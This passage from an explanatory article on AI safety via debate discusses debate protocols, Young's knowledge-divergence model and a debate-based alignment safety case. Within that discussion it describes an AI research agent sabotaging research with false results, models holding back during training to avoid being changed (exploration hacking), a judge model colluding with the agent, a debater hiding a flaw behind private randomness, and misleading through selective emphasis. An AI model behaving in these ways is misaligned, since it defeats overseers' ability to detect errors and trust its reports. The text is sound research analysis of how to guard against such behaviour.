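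Bob also can't write down a rule that covers every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would mark a particular question, and he is reset each time so that his answers don't depend on earlier ones. Testing him on a random sample of questions shows whether he marks too many. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate starts, which could be very hard. Irving considered building the rule gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he didn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so Bob's allowance can't simply be divided among them.

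In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε without correct answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time and using their answers to estimate the error rate. He said developers could also raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but admitted that this would set ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe.

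Dai also pointed out that all the evidence about one question may be a tiny share of all possible evidence. If the debate is about one drug, for example, Bob might be able to mark every question about that drug and overrule the judge on all of them. Irving's reply didn't address this. Measuring ε only over questions about that drug would prevent this, but the judge might be wrong about far more than 1% of them.

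### What if only Alice knows where the flaw is?

Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. In the earlier example with one false subclaim among ten, Alice could pick the false one, say that Bob's 90% is too high and score 0.9. With ρ = 10 and one level, an honest Alice can count on only 0.01, so she could score 90 times as much by lying.

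The soundness proof rules this out because Bob can run Alice's strategy and see which subclaim she would pick. In practice, this means running both debaters on the same model or similar ones. Irving concluded that any result of this kind needs some version of the condition "B knows what A knows".

Using the same weights may not be enough to meet this condition. In the formal model, Alice's strategy is a fixed function of the question and the debate so far, so a copy with the same input makes the same choice. But a real language model can make random choices in its private reasoning. Alice could pick two large primes at random, multiply them and make subclaims about where the smaller factor lies. She would know which subclaim was false, but a fresh copy of her would have to factor the product to find out.

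Irving proposes making the two models similar and also letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or her context (the text she is working from). In this example, Bob could then read the two primes. This protects him only if what he can read includes the knowledge Alice is using.

An honest Alice doesn't need to know as much as Bob, because the completeness theorem holds against a Bob of any size. Li and colleagues' protocol is also sound without equal knowledge, because Bob draws subclaims at random. But if Bob predicts rulings himself to reduce the number of human rulings needed, Alice can again benefit from knowing things he doesn't.

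### Can debaters know too much in common?

Young (2026) argues in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that equal knowledge, which protects Bob, also removes the advantage of debate. Young represents each possible output as a vector, and each model can only produce outputs in its own subspace. A vector *w* of length 1 represents what the developers want, and an output scores higher the further it points in that direction.

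The best score that model A can reach alone, *K*, is the length of *w*'s projection onto A's subspace. Young assumes that a debate between A and B reaches the best score possible in their combined subspace. Let η be the length of the additional part of *w* that B's subspace makes available. If A is at least as good as B on its own, debate improves the score by

Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

If *K* is 0.6, debate adds only about 0.008 when η is 0.1, but about 0.25 when η is also 0.6. If both models have the same subspace, η is zero and debate is no better than training one model on AI feedback. In Young's view, running both debaters on the same weights, as Irving and colleagues recommended in 2018, therefore eliminates debate's advantage.

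This conclusion doesn't apply to the problem that debate was designed to solve. Young's judge scores every output perfectly, so a single model can't gain by deceiving the judge, and the judge doesn't need an opponent to expose lies. The formula measures how much two models gain by combining what they know. Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect and that trained debaters may not reach the best joint result.

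Copies can also gain more from discussion than the formula suggests. They have the same knowledge in principle, but can make different mistakes on a given attempt. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of the same model discuss multiple-choice questions without a judge. In 6,925 discussions, the majority changed from right to wrong 253 times. Keeping the original majority every time would have prevented 251 of these changes, but also 804 corrections.

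Young also shows that competition can stop different models from combining their knowledge. In a simple game, the answer scores *R* if both models share what they know and *P* if both hold back, and each model gets a bonus for holding back. They share only if the bonus is less than *R* − *P*. With *R* = 1 and *P* = 0.6, a bonus of more than 0.4 makes the first model hold back, even if the second would have followed its example. The exact threshold doesn't carry over to debate, because debate is zero-sum, while both models in this game benefit from a good answer.

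Developers who use two different models may therefore have more knowledge available, but prover-estimator debate would give them weaker protection against lies.

### Where the proofs fit in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, shows how much else developers would need. They imagine an AI agent doing research for an AI company in an offline datacentre. It works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, then sends back a research paper. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four main claims:

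1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
3. Its error rate stays low during use.
4. A few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Proofs about debate support part of claim 1, by showing that suitable debaters of a realistic size exist, and part of claim 2, by showing that debate approximates the full human-judged computation. The rest has to come from elsewhere:

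| What the safety case needs | Available support |
|---|---|
| Suitable debaters exist | Debate theorems, under their assumptions |
| Training finds them | Results for much simpler games |
| Models don't hold back during training | No reliable method yet |
| Debate matches the full computation | Debate theorems, for stable arguments |
| The full computation is usually right | Theoretical arguments and tests of judges |
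| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training |
| A few errors are tolerable | Limits on what the agent can do |

A model might hold back during training to avoid being changed, which is called exploration hacking. Training can't reinforce an honest strategy that would earn more reward if the model never tries it. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. However, Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of a robust method a major gap.

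The full computation could be wrong for reasons other than a biased judge. Some knowledge, such as a sense of which research directions are promising, is hard to defend in a chain of subclaims. Alice could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination was designed to expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent. A model standing in for the human judge might collude with the agent to misrepresent people's judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

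They would also have a separately trained checker debate each finished paper several times, and use the paper only if it passed every time. Li and colleagues' protocol suits this better than prover-estimator debate, because its guarantee covers each question. But one suggested question is whether the paper contains any untrue claims. If a paper makes 200 claims, the answer "no" depends on all 200 being true, so ρ is 200 and neither protocol can efficiently reward an honest defence. Developers could debate each claim separately, but that would take at least 200 debates.

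A low error rate is safe only if the errors can't add up to serious harm. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad, it makes about ten bad ones. This may be acceptable if successful sabotage would require 50, but not if the agent can spread those 50 over several runs. Buhl and colleagues would therefore reset the datacentre after each run. Their argument doesn't cover settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

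The agent could also mislead people without saying anything false, for instance by choosing which results to emphasise. As Holland and colleagues point out, a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate transcript conveys. Buhl and colleagues would have the models debate the agent's individual actions as well as its finished paper, but this could miss actions that are harmful only in combination.
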